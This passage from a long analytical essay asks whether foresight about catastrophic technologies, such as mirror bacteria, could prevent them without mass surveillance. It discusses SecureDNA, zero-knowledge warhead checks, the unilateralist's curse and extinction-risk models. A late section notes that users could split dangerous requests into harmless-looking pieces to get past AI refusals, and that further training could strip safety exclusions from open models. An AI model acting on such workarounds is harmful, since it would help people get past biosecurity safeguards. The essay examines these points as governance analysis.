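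The holder could instead publish the class of danger without the method. That lets the public see what it would give up under a ban, but not whether the danger is real, and it can attract the wrong people. In his 2023 notes, Nielsen compares this to folk tales in which saying a demon's true name summons it. He thinks early warnings about AI seem to have inspired several power-seeking people to found what became the leading AI companies.

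Cryptography can at least keep the holder from changing its claims undetected. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of software flaws that its models have found. Before it notifies a program's maintainers, it publishes only a date and a hash of the finding, a short fingerprint that is easy to compute from the text but practically impossible to reverse. When the company later reveals the finding, anyone can check whether the text matches the fingerprint. Readers still have to trust the dates, which come from the company's own records.

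The map's holder could publish a hash of every entry and let a panel choose some at random to open. Suppose the map has 1,000 entries and 50 are false. A panel that opened 60 would have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry. If the holder had added only one false entry, to block a competitor, the chance would be 6 per cent. Random checks would therefore probably catch a holder who lies often but miss a single well-chosen lie. Opening 60 entries would also expose the dangerous information in them to the panel.

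### Screening DNA against a hidden list

The SecureDNA system already checks laboratories' orders for custom DNA against a list that the people checking cannot read. A few sequences could help someone make a dangerous virus, and publishing a list of them would help the people it was meant to stop. Customers also want to keep their own sequences private, since these may be trade secrets. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes how SecureDNA keeps both the list and the orders secret.

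The software cuts each order into short pieces and compares them with pieces of the listed hazards. Simply hashing both sets would not hide them, because a short piece has few enough possible values that a computer could hash them all and look for matches. SecureDNA therefore adds a secret key, k, which neither the manufacturer nor the database knows. In a common version of this technique, the manufacturer turns a piece into a number m and raises it to a random power r before sending it to the key's keeper, who raises the result to the power k. The manufacturer then undoes r:

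((mʳ)ᵏ)^(1/r) = mᵏ.

The keeper never sees m, and the manufacturer never learns k, because the arithmetic uses a number system in which finding the power from the result is impractical. The database holds only the transformed versions of the hazards and reports whether any of them match. The keeper also limits the number of requests, so nobody can try every possible piece.

A thief who stole k could undo all this, so the designers split it among several servers. Suppose k is the height at which a curve y = k + ax + bx² crosses the vertical axis, and each of five servers holds a different point on the curve. Any three points determine the curve and therefore k, but two points are compatible with every possible value of k. The servers use their shares jointly without ever reconstructing k, and they replace the shares regularly, so a thief would have to break into three servers between replacements.

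Splitting a map's key in this way would be much safer than giving five governments a copy each. If each again had a 10 per cent chance of losing its share, the chance of losing three or more shares would be about 0.9 per cent, compared with a 41 per cent chance of losing at least one full copy. But once three governments had opened an entry, each could keep what it had read.

Baum and colleagues tested the system on 67 million base pairs of DNA (the units of its sequence) that companies in the United States, Europe and China had made. More than 99 per cent of the sequences passed, and all those the system would have refused were closely related to listed hazards. The database also returns a signed, dated record showing that a manufacturer checked an order against a particular version of the list.

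That record does not show that the list is correct. Scientists can add a new threat without the servers, or even the other contributors, learning what it is. The designers say that "no one" knows the full list, "by design". This protects very well against theft, but a mistaken or malicious entry could go unnoticed until someone complained that the system had refused a harmless order.

The working system also requires more trust than the design suggests. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025) found that a curator does hold the readable list, and that one foundation generates the key, issues the certificates and releases the software. It also found that the servers did not properly verify who was contacting them, which could have let an attacker who controlled a corrupted server bypass the limit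 on requests. This flaw was in the engineering around the cryptography, which was itself sound, and a later version fixed it. The paper also noted that no law required manufacturers to screen orders.

SecureDNA's developers told Sherman and colleagues that keeping their hazard list secret was not very important, partly because public documents already describe most known hazards. Secrecy matters mainly for the few newly discovered ones. A technology map would consist largely of newly discovered dangers, so leaking it would do far more harm than leaking the list.

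### Comparing warheads without looking inside

Arms inspectors face the reverse problem. A country that agrees to dismantle nuclear warheads has to convince inspectors that the warheads are real without showing how they work. Earlier proposals used an electronic "information barrier", which measures the object and displays only "valid" or "invalid", but the host could tamper with the electronics and the inspector could use them to spy.

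*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposes never recording the secret. The inspector and host agree on a reference warhead. The host then privately loads sets of detectors with the "negative" of the image a neutron beam would produce after passing through that warhead. The inspector chooses at random which set to use with which object, and the beam adds the object's image to the negative. If the two match, they cancel out, and every detector shows the same total, apart from random noise, as if no object had been in the beam.

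A host who wants to pass off a fake can prepare a falsified negative to match it, but the deception works only if the inspector pairs the two. With one reference and one fake, the chance of escaping detection is one half after the first round and halves with each further round. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50 per cent after one round and 95 per cent after five.

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tried this with aluminium and steel cubes in place of warheads. They compared one matching arrangement and four altered ones with a reference. The method confirmed objects practically identical to the reference and could identify those that differed significantly. The inspector learned nothing from a match, because she could have generated the same random noise herself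 without attending. A mismatch reveals something about the object, which gives the host a reason not to cheat. They used only one beam energy and viewed the cubes from one direction, so the test was much simpler than inspecting a real warhead.

The method shows only that objects are alike. In their review *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at the American weapons laboratory Sandia point out that every object could match perfectly and still be "an empty container". Inspectors need some other reason to trust the reference, such as having picked it from a missile in service, and must then keep track of it between inspections. They also note that governments may have mixed motives. A host might deliberately fail a test now and then to keep others guessing about its weapons.

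### Why a forecast of catastrophe is harder to prove

Warhead inspectors borrowed the idea of a zero-knowledge proof from cryptography. Such a proof convinces someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. In computing, the statement is "I executed this program on this input and obtained this output," according to *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026). The prover has to express the whole computation as a fixed network of additions and multiplications. Anyone can then check a short proof in milliseconds, even if the computation took hours.

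This already works for some dangerous information. Cuéllar and colleagues proved that they knew how to trigger real flaws in older versions of widely used software, including the Heartbleed flaw in the encryption program OpenSSL, without revealing how. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) describes a similar method for attacks on Ethereum, a blockchain. The proof follows exactly the same rules as Ethereum, so a valid proof guarantees that the attack would work.

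There are no such rules for the claim "This research path leads to catastrophe." A mapmaker could prove something narrower, such as that a public simulator, run on a secret design, predicted an energy release above a stated limit. But if the simulator left out a reaction, as the Castle Bravo designers did, the mapmaker would have a valid proof of a wrong answer. The full claim also depends on how many people could build the device, whether anyone could defend against it and what researchers would do next, and no simulator settles those questions. Even a successful proof would reveal to everyone that a dangerous design exists and is worth looking for.

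*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020) separates hiding information from verifying it, comparing the first to a letter's envelope and the second to its signature. SecureDNA and the warhead protocol both hide information very well. To verify it, SecureDNA relies on a curator who knows biology, and the warhead protocol relies on a warhead taken from a real missile. Nobody has an agreed example of a civilisation-ending technology to compare a suspected one with, and obtaining one would defeat the purpose of identifying such technologies before they are built.

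Cryptography could still show that the holder had not altered an entry, that a laboratory had checked its plans against the current version of the map, or that three of five governments had approved a request. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a prototype that tracks warheads under a treaty in a similar way without revealing sensitive operational data. But people or AI systems that had seen the evidence would have to judge whether an entry belonged on the map.

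### The most optimistic holder decides

More holders make checking easier, but they also make it more likely that someone will act on the map. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this happens even if every holder wants only the common good. Suppose that each of N parties can release or build something whose true value to the world is V, and that each estimates V with some random error. If V is negative and each party has probability p of wrongly thinking it positive, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

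1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, p, the chance that any one party acts, is about 16 per cent. The outcome depends on the party that most underrates the danger, so the chance that somebody acts rises from about 50 per cent with four parties to 82 per cent with ten and 97 per cent with twenty.

Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and each kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy did more harm than publication would. A person who keeps a secret alone can also change his mind. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction and decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and told his colleagues,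 which led to the British bomb project.

The same mathematics applies when any one party can block something good. Bostrom and colleagues cite the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. If any one member of an international body could add a technology to the forbidden list, the list would fill up with harmless ones, but if any one member could veto an entry, a real danger could stay off it.

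Voting reduces both problems. With five holders and the numbers above, the chance of a harmful release is 58 per cent if anyone may act alone and about 3 per cent if three must agree. This assumes that everyone obeys the vote and makes mistakes independently. Holders who cannot consult one another can still be more cautious. In one version of the model, a party that knows three others face the same choice should act only if its estimate of the benefit exceeds one standard deviation of the error, rather than merely zero. Sharing all the evidence until everyone agrees may not be possible here, because sharing it can itself be dangerous.

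Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now call progress came from individuals who defied the majority, and that their rule would probably have told Ellsberg not to leak the Pentagon Papers. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue that people who act alone have a good record. That record is weaker evidence about a map of catastrophes, because a bad leak could end human history and leave nobody to weigh it against the good ones. But it does apply to bans on technologies wrongly listed as dangerous. An insider who discovered that an entry was bogus would need a way to expose it without publishing the rest of the map, such as a second panel that could open entries and overrule the first.

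### Provably beneficial surveillance

Nielsen's broader goal is provably beneficial surveillance, his term for a system that would detect and suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as those people have today. He uses "provable" to mean very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs where possible and strong practical safeguards elsewhere. He does not expect a proof of the whole system, because it would operate in the real world. He suggests this approach as an alternative to concentrating on provably safe AI, which he thinks helps only if well-intentioned people build the AI.

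Nielsen finds some encouragement in how badly governments have designed surveillance so far, because it leaves obvious things to improve. Most systems have had little outside oversight or competition, and have seldom divided the work among people with different motives. By 2026 he was citing DNA screening and warhead inspection as promising beginnings. He wants the design itself to protect people's rights, because a trusted authority is a single point of failure and "a recipe for authoritarianism". He says this is not possible "with current understanding".

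SecureDNA splits its key, in line with Nielsen's advice to divide power, but one foundation is still at the root of the system. Its task is also far easier than guarding a technology map would be, because it looks for exact matches to known sequences in orders that customers choose to submit. A system guarding the map would have to recognise many kinds of research, including work that its owners wanted to hide, and someone would still have to decide what the system should look for.

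## Can an identified technology be left unbuilt without mass surveillance?

Even if a superintelligence correctly identifies a catastrophic technology and people believe the warning, they still have to keep anyone from building it, possibly for centuries. Bostrom thinks some technologies would require continuous monitoring of everyone. The main attraction of identifying dangerous technologies is that, with enough warning, people might prevent them with far less monitoring.

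### What Bostrom thinks restriction can achieve

Bostrom thinks a general halt to technology is hopeless, but he accepts that limited restrictions can be sensible. He would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, because a method that needed less energy or a smaller plant would make bomb material easier to produce, and slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly compensate for that. He would also avoid work on biological weapons and on forms of climate engineering that would let one person drastically change the climate. He would prefer more work on detecting disease outbreaks and secret weapons programmes.

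Choosing to leave a technology unbuilt makes sense only if people have some clue to its danger in advance. Nick Bostrom, who compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn, allows for this by giving the balls textures that hint at their danger. He also imagines many people drawing from the urn, hoping for money, fame and citations. One careful researcher who leaves a ball alone then achieves little, because someone else may take it.

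He still thinks delay is worthwhile, even if every possible technology will eventually exist. A delay of a few years could let a protective technology arrive first, or shorten the time society faces the danger without one. Society might also be better at handling the danger by then.

Bostrom considers several narrower measures and finds that none works in general. Secrecy often fails, and even perfect secrecy does not stop others from making the same discovery. Controlling materials works only while they are scarce. Punishment does not deter people who accept their own destruction. Risk assessment reduces risk only if it leads to some other measure, and a technology map is essentially a very ambitious risk assessment. Ćirković does not specify any measures, writing only that they could suppress the key threats "one way or another".

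Bostrom is pessimistic about general protection, including against black balls that nobody has identified, but he thinks targeted measures could partly protect against a limited set of dangers. For biology, he suggests background checks on staff in some laboratories, licences for amateurs, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a machine to make it. He also points out that a new technology may be hard to use for its first few years, when screening a small number of specialists could make a real difference. A map would turn unknown dangers into known ones, so people could rely on such measures more often.

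### Mirror life

The warning about mirror life is the closest real case of scientists identifying a possibly catastrophic technology and trying to leave it unbuilt. Many molecules come in left- and right-handed versions that are mirror images of each other. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones. Chemists can already make some mirror-image proteins and DNA, which might become long-lasting medicines because the body is slow to break them down. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, which would consist entirely of such molecules. Evolution could not produce one from existing life, because it works in small steps and cannot reverse all of a cell's molecules at once.

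Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned in *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* (*Science*, December 2024) that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might respond only weakly to a mirror bacterium, because they depend heavily on the shapes of molecules. The viruses that normally infect bacteria could not infect it, and many of the creatures that eat bacteria might leave it alone, so it could spread like an invasive species with few natural enemies. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

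Adamala and colleagues doubted that safeguards would be enough. Scientists could try to design mirror bacteria to survive only in a laboratory, but evolution or human error might defeat the design, and accidents happen even in highly secure laboratories. Another group could also copy the work and leave out the safeguards. Medicines and resistant crops might protect some people and places, but nobody could protect whole ecosystems. The World Health Organization (WHO) makes the same point in its *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life*. The benefits looked small, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules without a living mirror cell. Adamala and colleagues concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

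The warning could have come earlier. According to WHO, scientists had discussed the risk informally for decades, but nobody assessed it thoroughly until building such an organism began to look possible. Kate Adamala, a University of Minnesota biologist, had been working on components for mirror cells. In a letter in Issues in Science and Technology's *A Firebreak for Mirror Life* (2025), she writes that she missed the early warning signs even though she also worked on biosafety. The evidence came from ecology and medicine, outside her fields, and she changed her mind only when others presented it. She thinks scientists were lucky to catch the problem in time.

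A superintelligence that knew all these fields would have needed less luck, and there is slight evidence that AI can make the connection. One of the scientists behind the warning questioned Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, while trying not to give away the answer, and the model reasoned correctly about the threat. It had done much worse without an expert's guidance. The test was also easier than a real search, because the questioner already knew there was a danger to find.

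### Why the scientists published

Publishing the warning risked telling the wrong people about a new way to cause a catastrophe. The *Technical Report on Mirror Bacteria*, which the scientists released with their paper, acknowledges this risk and says that drawing attention to a threat is not always the best way to reduce it. The scientists published partly because well-intentioned researchers would probably have created mirror bacteria eventually if nobody had raised serious concerns. Several of the people who needed to hear the warning were the ones most likely to create the bacteria.

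In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American policy research organisation, later argued against secrecy for other reasons. They consider it infeasible because the materials and skills exist all over the world, and destabilising because openness helps rival countries trust one another. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, published on The Roots of Progress, a blog that usually champions technological progress, likewise describes the threat as avoidable only if people have common knowledge of it.

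Publishing the warning was also fairly safe because the technology was so far from completion that a reader could not simply go and make a mirror bacterium. The 2024 paper put it at least a decade away, and *Mirror life*, a set of slides presented in April 2025, gave 10 to 30 years. James Smith, director of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which was set up to organise discussion of the risk, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that people estimate developing the technology would cost $500 million to $1 billion.

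This case shows that a technology map would not always have to be secret. If a dangerous technology would take many years and large sums to build, the map's holder could publish the warning with enough evidence for independent scientists to check it. That would avoid much of the trouble with secret verdicts. A warning about a weapon that anyone could make at home would have to stay secret, and it would be much harder to verify.

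### Where to stop

*Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* (Ireland, 2026) reports that preventing mirror life is proving harder than it might sound, even though John Glass, one of the scientists behind the 2024 warning, says that "pretty much everyone agrees" nobody should create it. Deciding which earlier steps to avoid is harder. Adamala and colleagues would stop research that aims to create mirror bacteria, and would prevent anyone from making a complete set of mirror genes or of the proteins a mirror cell needs. They also recommend considering a system to monitor purchases of certain mirror-image building blocks.

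They would not add restrictions on mirror molecules for medicine and most other research, and they want most work on building ordinary cells from non-living parts to continue. Scientists could also develop ways to detect mirror bacteria, and study how immune systems react to mirror molecules, without making any of the bacteria. They want to ensure that anyone who tried to create mirror life would face several difficult, expensive and slow steps.

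John Evans and four colleagues proposed a more flexible approach in 2025, in which researchers would stop at decision points to deliberate before going further. Gerald Epstein, a physical scientist at RAND, replied in Issues in Science and Technology that this works well for researchers who follow the rules but not for people who want to cause a catastrophe. He argues that such people cannot currently do the expensive foundational research themselves, so the way to stop them is "to not do their work for them". He wants a firebreak too wide for them to cross alone, even if that means losing some useful science.

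A firebreak reduces the need for surveillance because a long project gives monitors many chances to notice it. Suppose that inspections and purchase records have a 30 per cent chance of exposing a secret project in any one year. A project that takes ten years would escape with probability

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 3 per cent,

while a project that takes one year would escape 70 per cent of the time. If legitimate scientists had already done nine years of the work, even fairly good monitoring would usually fail. These figures assume that each year's chance is independent, which is optimistic, since a project that hides well in its first year may go on hiding well.

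Some scientists doubt the danger itself. The American National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the proceedings of a workshop, reports that participants held a wide range of opinions about how immune systems would respond. British scientific advisers pointed out that the reversed shapes that could hide a mirror bacterium might also make it worse at infecting cells, according to a Russian-language article, kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни* (2026). A mirror bacterium would also start at a disadvantage because it could use fewer of the available nutrients, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. Adamala and colleagues reply that many environments contain enough nutrients that have no handedness. Tests on mirror molecules could settle parts of this dispute, but nobody could observe how a whole mirror bacterium behaves without making one.

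Others prefer to discuss how to govern the work rather than whether to stop it. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) describes a meeting of more than 125 people, hosted by two American universities, that deliberately took this approach. If the 2024 warning is right, rules that develop alongside the science would come too late, because nobody could retrieve the first organism that escaped.

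### What institutions had done by late 2026

Research funders acted first. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, several American funders confirmed that they would not pay for research aimed at creating mirror life, or said that the biology they paid for should avoid enabling it. Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to its list of topics with a potential for misuse. Researchers, funders and policymakers also signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly showed it would not pose severe risks. Some of the paper's co-authors argued in Think Global Health that scientists' self-restraint was not enough and that governments needed to turn it into lasting policy.

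International bodies and governments had mostly published advice. WHO issued its explanation of the risk. According to kz24.news, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned in 2026 that self-replicating mirror cells might spread past natural barriers. The US Congressional Research Service described scientists' calls for a moratorium in its report *Mirror Life*. In July 2026 Kalra and colleagues were still recommending that American officials pursue legislation and treaties, which take a long time to negotiate.

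Kalra and colleagues also recommend that the United States work with China first, and commit clearly to not developing mirror life even if it suspects that another country is doing so. This would be strange advice about most weapons, but a second country with mirror bacteria would add to the danger without protecting itself from the first. Kalra and colleagues expect that some people might still try to develop mirror life because they reject the scientists' concerns, believe they could control the organism, or think it would make a controllable weapon.

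Mirror life is therefore an unusually favourable case for restraint, because it would be expensive, would take many years, and offers little that people can't get in other ways. Even so, nearly two years after the warning, restraint still depended largely on funders' policies and scientists' good will.

### Technologies people have given up

The modern debate about relinquishing technology began in April 2000, when Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in *Wired*. He feared that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would give small groups the power to destroy, and he saw no realistic alternative to limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that a broad ban would require a totalitarian government and would drive the work underground, leaving responsible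 scientists unable to develop defences. But he accepted "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as not building machines that could copy themselves in the natural environment.

They disagreed less about surveillance than this suggests. Joy admitted that verifying relinquishment would be difficult, requiring inspections on an unprecedented scale that would conflict with privacy and trade secrets. Neither explained how to find the few technologies that needed relinquishing, which is what a technology map is meant to do.

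AI governance scholar Matthijs Maas argues in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people underrate the history of technological restraint because technologies nobody built leave few traces, so people remember arms races instead. Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) lists many examples of such restraint, including human cloning, genetic changes to human embryos, climate engineering and gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population.

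Many abandoned technologies are poor evidence that a technology can be left unbuilt without mass surveillance, because people had little reason to want them. The United States spent about 15 years and a billion dollars trying to build a nuclear-powered bomber, then cancelled the project in 1961 when long-range missiles had made the aircraft unnecessary. In 1950 Szilard described a type of hydrogen bomb meant to make the world uninhabitable. Governments had little use for a weapon that would also kill their own citizens, and as far as Nielsen knows, nobody has built one. He also doubts that it would be as destructive as Szilard expected.

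Biological weapons are a more mixed case. President Nixon renounced them in 1969, partly because the United States already had nuclear weapons and saw limited military value in biological ones. Most countries then joined a treaty banning them, which came into force in 1975 but had no system of inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly expanded its programme. A country that had given up these weapons could not tell from the treaty alone whether a rival had too.

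Gene editing of human embryos shows how one person can break a widely shared norm. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had altered as embryos. A court jailed him, and other scientists condemned the work, but the children had already been born. The norm has still prevented the practice from becoming common, which is enough for a technology that harms a few people at a time but not for one that could end civilisation on its first use.

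Restraint can also be a mistake. Grace cites an American ban on human trials of strep A vaccines, which lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s while the infection killed about half a million people a year. Some of those people might have lived if scientists had continued the research. A technology map with many false alarms would lead to more cases like this.

People have found it harder to give up technologies that were both dangerous and useful. Laser enrichment of uranium, Bostrom's example of a technology to discourage, went ahead because it promised cheaper fuel, and in 2012 American regulators licensed a company to build a plant that would use it. Governments did phase out CFCs, but industry had substitutes. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, which Bostrom partly credits to treaties and efforts to stop their spread. Those efforts rely heavily on controlling uranium and plutonium, not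 on watching ordinary people.

### Would someone else discover it anyway?

Secrecy fails against independent rediscovery, but restraint can reduce it by leaving fewer people working nearby. Suppose that twenty laboratories study a field, and that each has a 1 per cent chance per year of finding a certain dangerous technology. The chance that somebody finds it within a year is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18 per cent,

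and it reaches 50 per cent after about three and a half years. If funders persuaded all but two of the laboratories to work on something else, it would take about 34 years to reach 50 per cent. Nobody would have to monitor the public to achieve this.

AI could remove the benefit. If the two remaining laboratories used it to work a hundred times faster, the chance of discovery would reach 50 per cent after about four months. This assumes that experiments would speed up as much as thinking, but they probably would not.

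Rediscovery may not be inevitable if Nielsen is right that people will leave nearly all possible technologies uninvented. He accepts that something like technological determinism may hold for basic technologies, where people in many places reach the same inventions, but not for more advanced ones. On this view, a technology might stay unbuilt because nobody happens to look for it.

How easily a dangerous technology can be left unbuilt depends on how close it is to things people want. If it is far from all of them, people will probably never find it unless a map of dangerous technologies leaks. If it is close to a profitable drug or a better battery, they may reach it by accident. Even a cheap, simple device can depend on advanced knowledge, as fire would on Nielsen's magnesium planet, so its simplicity is a poor guide to how soon people will discover it. A map should therefore record how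 close each danger is to useful research, because restraint will fail first for the closest ones.

### Building the protection first

People could also develop defences before anyone builds the dangerous technology, an approach called differential technological development. Identifying dangerous technologies in advance would make this much easier, because researchers would know which defences they needed. Nielsen uses fire as an example of protection without surveillance of everyone. People changed building materials, installed alarms and wrote fire codes rather than making matches safe. By 2014 the United States was spending more than 300 billion dollars a year on fire safety, or over 900 dollars per American. That is several times the 140 dollars per person that Bostrom estimated for his surveillance system. Rich countries can evidently afford expensive protection when the danger is familiar.

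For biological threats, Nielsen mentions wearable devices that would detect a threat and help the immune system respond to it, and buildings secured against germs, though he considers both ideas speculative. In his 2023 notes, he also warns that the market supplies too little safety, because much of the benefit goes to people who didn't pay for it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, has called for technology that favours defence, but Nielsen thinks neither Buterin nor Bostrom has explained how to make it profitable. Nielsen considers taxing technologies for the harm they do to others, though it is hard to set a tax for harm that has not happened yet.

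*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and argues that faster progress in general would make people safer. It assumes that every dangerous technology has an antidote, and argues that the two are more likely to arrive together if people invent many things at once.

The effect is small. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, including one black ball and its antidote. If people draw the balls one at a time in random order, the black ball comes out before the antidote half the time. If they draw ten at a time, the two come out together one time in eleven, so the black ball still comes first about 45 per cent of the time. Researchers with an accurate map could do much better by working on the antidote first.

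The assumption that every danger has an antidote is also doubtful. The essay infers it from the fact that useful technologies greatly outnumber black balls, but that does not mean any of them stops a particular danger. Adamala and colleagues think no defence against mirror bacteria could protect ecosystems worldwide. A map would be most valuable in such cases, since leaving the technology unbuilt may be the only protection.

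The essay's objections to selective restrictions are stronger. A clumsy restriction could delay protective technologies along with dangerous ones, as when rules against biological weapons slow biosafety research. Restrictions also mainly constrain the people most willing to follow them. A ban on laser enrichment would stop companies that wanted to make reactor fuel but would do much less to stop a government that wanted bombs.

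### When AI does most of the research

If AI systems did most of the world's research, their developers could train them to refuse to work on a few identified technologies. Enforcement would then mean monitoring a small number of data centres, which use enormous amounts of electricity and are hard to hide, rather than monitoring scientists. *The Economist* has already proposed restrictions on AI systems that could help create mirror life, according to kz24.news.

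This arrangement would still involve monitoring. An AI has to recognise a dangerous project to refuse it, and a user could divide the work into harmless-looking requests. The system would then have to remember requests and connect them, perhaps across many users. Automated software could do this without any human reading the records, and the monitoring would be far narrower than recording everyone's conversations, but a company or government would still hold a detailed record of what many of the world's scientists were trying to learn.

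The arrangement also fails if some systems do not refuse dangerous work. Suppose AI makes the world's research effort a hundred times as large, and 99 per cent of it comes from systems that do refuse. The other 1 per cent would equal all the research people do today, and some of it could come from military programmes and companies with seemingly good reasons to remove the limits.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make this worse. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that they were about four months behind the best closed models. If that gap held, a company whose new system could work out how to build a black ball would have about four months before people outside its control had a system of similar general ability. The estimate covers general ability, so the gap could be longer in a specialised field such as biology.

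Developers of open models have tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of them. The Arc Institute, an American research organisation, excluded a broad class of viruses, including those that infect people, when it trained Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences. As intended, the model is very poor at producing such viruses. Nielsen thinks it nearly certain that further training could quickly remove this protection, and Evo 2's developers warned that it might. Companies have a commercial reason to remove it, because gene therapies need viruses that can enter human cells.

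Someone who asked an open model how to create mirror life would still need a laboratory, equipment, skilled staff, materials and perhaps half a billion dollars. People can restrain technologies that need such resources by controlling access to them, even if the models give good advice. If a technology needs only information and common materials, open models would remove most of the remaining protection.

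### How much monitoring would remain

The monitoring still needed would depend on who could cause the catastrophe and why. For an accident like the strangelet disaster, a convincing warning would provide most of the protection. Bostrom warns that one group's caution achieves little if careless groups go ahead later. But the experiments most often discussed need huge machines that are difficult to hide. Regulators would have to review the plans of a few dozen facilities, and independent scientists would have to check the warning. If ordinary laboratory equipment could cause the same accident, regulators would have to monitor many more places.

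Knowing about a danger does less to prevent damage that builds up from millions of small acts, because each person still gains from doing harm. Bostrom imagines an act that saves people a small share of their income but would devastate civilisation if half the world did it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1 per cent would tempt half the world. A warning before the product existed would let governments deal with a few manufacturers instead of billions of customers. They could then check compliance by measuring the damage itself. In 2018 scientists noticed from air samples that emissions of a banned CFC had been rising, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell again soon afterwards, without anyone having to monitor people's homes.

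A weapon that makes a first strike safe is a harder problem, because governments that foresaw it would also see what they might gain from building it. Monitoring would focus on governments and their suppliers, through inspections, satellites and treaties, and could leave ordinary citizens alone. But inspectors might struggle to recognise a technology for tracking submarines, since it could combine ordinary sensors and software that oceanographers also use. Foresight might help more by giving governments time to reduce their arsenals or protect them in other ways. Bostrom notes that it would help greatly if even a few powerful states became friendlier, and that such a weapon would cause much less alarm between countries like Finland and Sweden.

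Bostrom's case for mass surveillance concerns technologies that would let a small group destroy civilisation. If every route to such a technology includes a scarce material or an expensive step, monitoring can focus there. If a thousand laboratories with fifty staff each could attempt to build it, inspectors would have to watch 50,000 people at work, or about one in 160,000 of the world's population. Scientists would have to avoid groundwork that would make the difficult step easier, and governments would have to inspect one another's laboratories as well as their own. For mirror life, this level of monitoring looks achievable for now.

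If the only difficult step is the idea itself, people would have to act much earlier. They could steer research away from a whole field before it had many scientists, since experts who were later shut out might guess the reason. That would need little surveillance at first, but it might prevent much useful research, and it would have to work in every country for as long as the danger lasted. If the idea still spread, and anyone could carry it out with common materials, knowing about the danger in advance would no longer help. That would leave a defence, if one existed, or something close to the surveillance that Bostrom described.

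## Would such foresight end the period of high extinction risk?

If a superintelligence draws a good technology map and people leave the catastrophic technologies on it unbuilt, humanity might be safe for good, or it might only gain a century or two. The difference matters most to longtermists, who think the best thing people can do today is usually whatever most benefits the far future. Many of them hold the time of perils view, that today's high risk of extinction will not last. If a map could end the danger, the years spent drawing it would be among the most important in history. Surviving this century would achieve less if new dangers kept arriving anyway, because some later century would probably end in disaster.

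### What surviving a century is worth

The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, at one in six. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that such a high estimate can weaken the case for putting risk reduction ahead of almost everything else, although people usually take it to strengthen that case.

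His simplest model gives every century the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

v × (1 − r) ÷ r.

If the risk of extinction is 20 per cent a century, the future is worth only four centuries like the present one. If it is 0.1 per cent, the future is worth 999. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f, without changing later risks, adds f × v, where v is the value of one century, however high or low the risk is. Removing all of this century's risk would therefore add the value of just one extra century, since the survivors would face the same risk in the next.

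The result changes if the danger ends. Suppose that the risk stays at r for N centuries and then drops permanently. Cutting this century's risk by f now gains about

f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × V,

where V is the value of the safer future that follows. Thorstad takes a risk of 20 per cent and an action that reduces it by a tenth, to 18 per cent. If the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.1 per cent a century, the action is worth 16 centuries. If the danger lasts ten centuries, the action is worth 2.8. If it lasts fifty, the action is worth 0.1, the same as if the danger never ended. The later risk also has to be very low. At 1 per cent a century, the action is worth only 1.6 centuries even if the danger lasts just two.

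People could go on using a technology map long after this century. Thorstad's model covers this too, because cutting the risk by f in every century is worth

(f ÷ (1 − f)) × (v ÷ r).

If the extinction risk is 20 per cent per century, a 90 per cent cut adds 45 centuries to humanity's expected future, a 99 per cent cut adds 495, and a 99.9 per cent cut adds nearly 5,000. Most of the long-run value of a map of catastrophic technologies would therefore come from finding the last few that it misses. But the calculation assumes that the map works for ever, and Thorstad finds it hard to believe that institutions founded today could still be lowering the risk millions of years from now.

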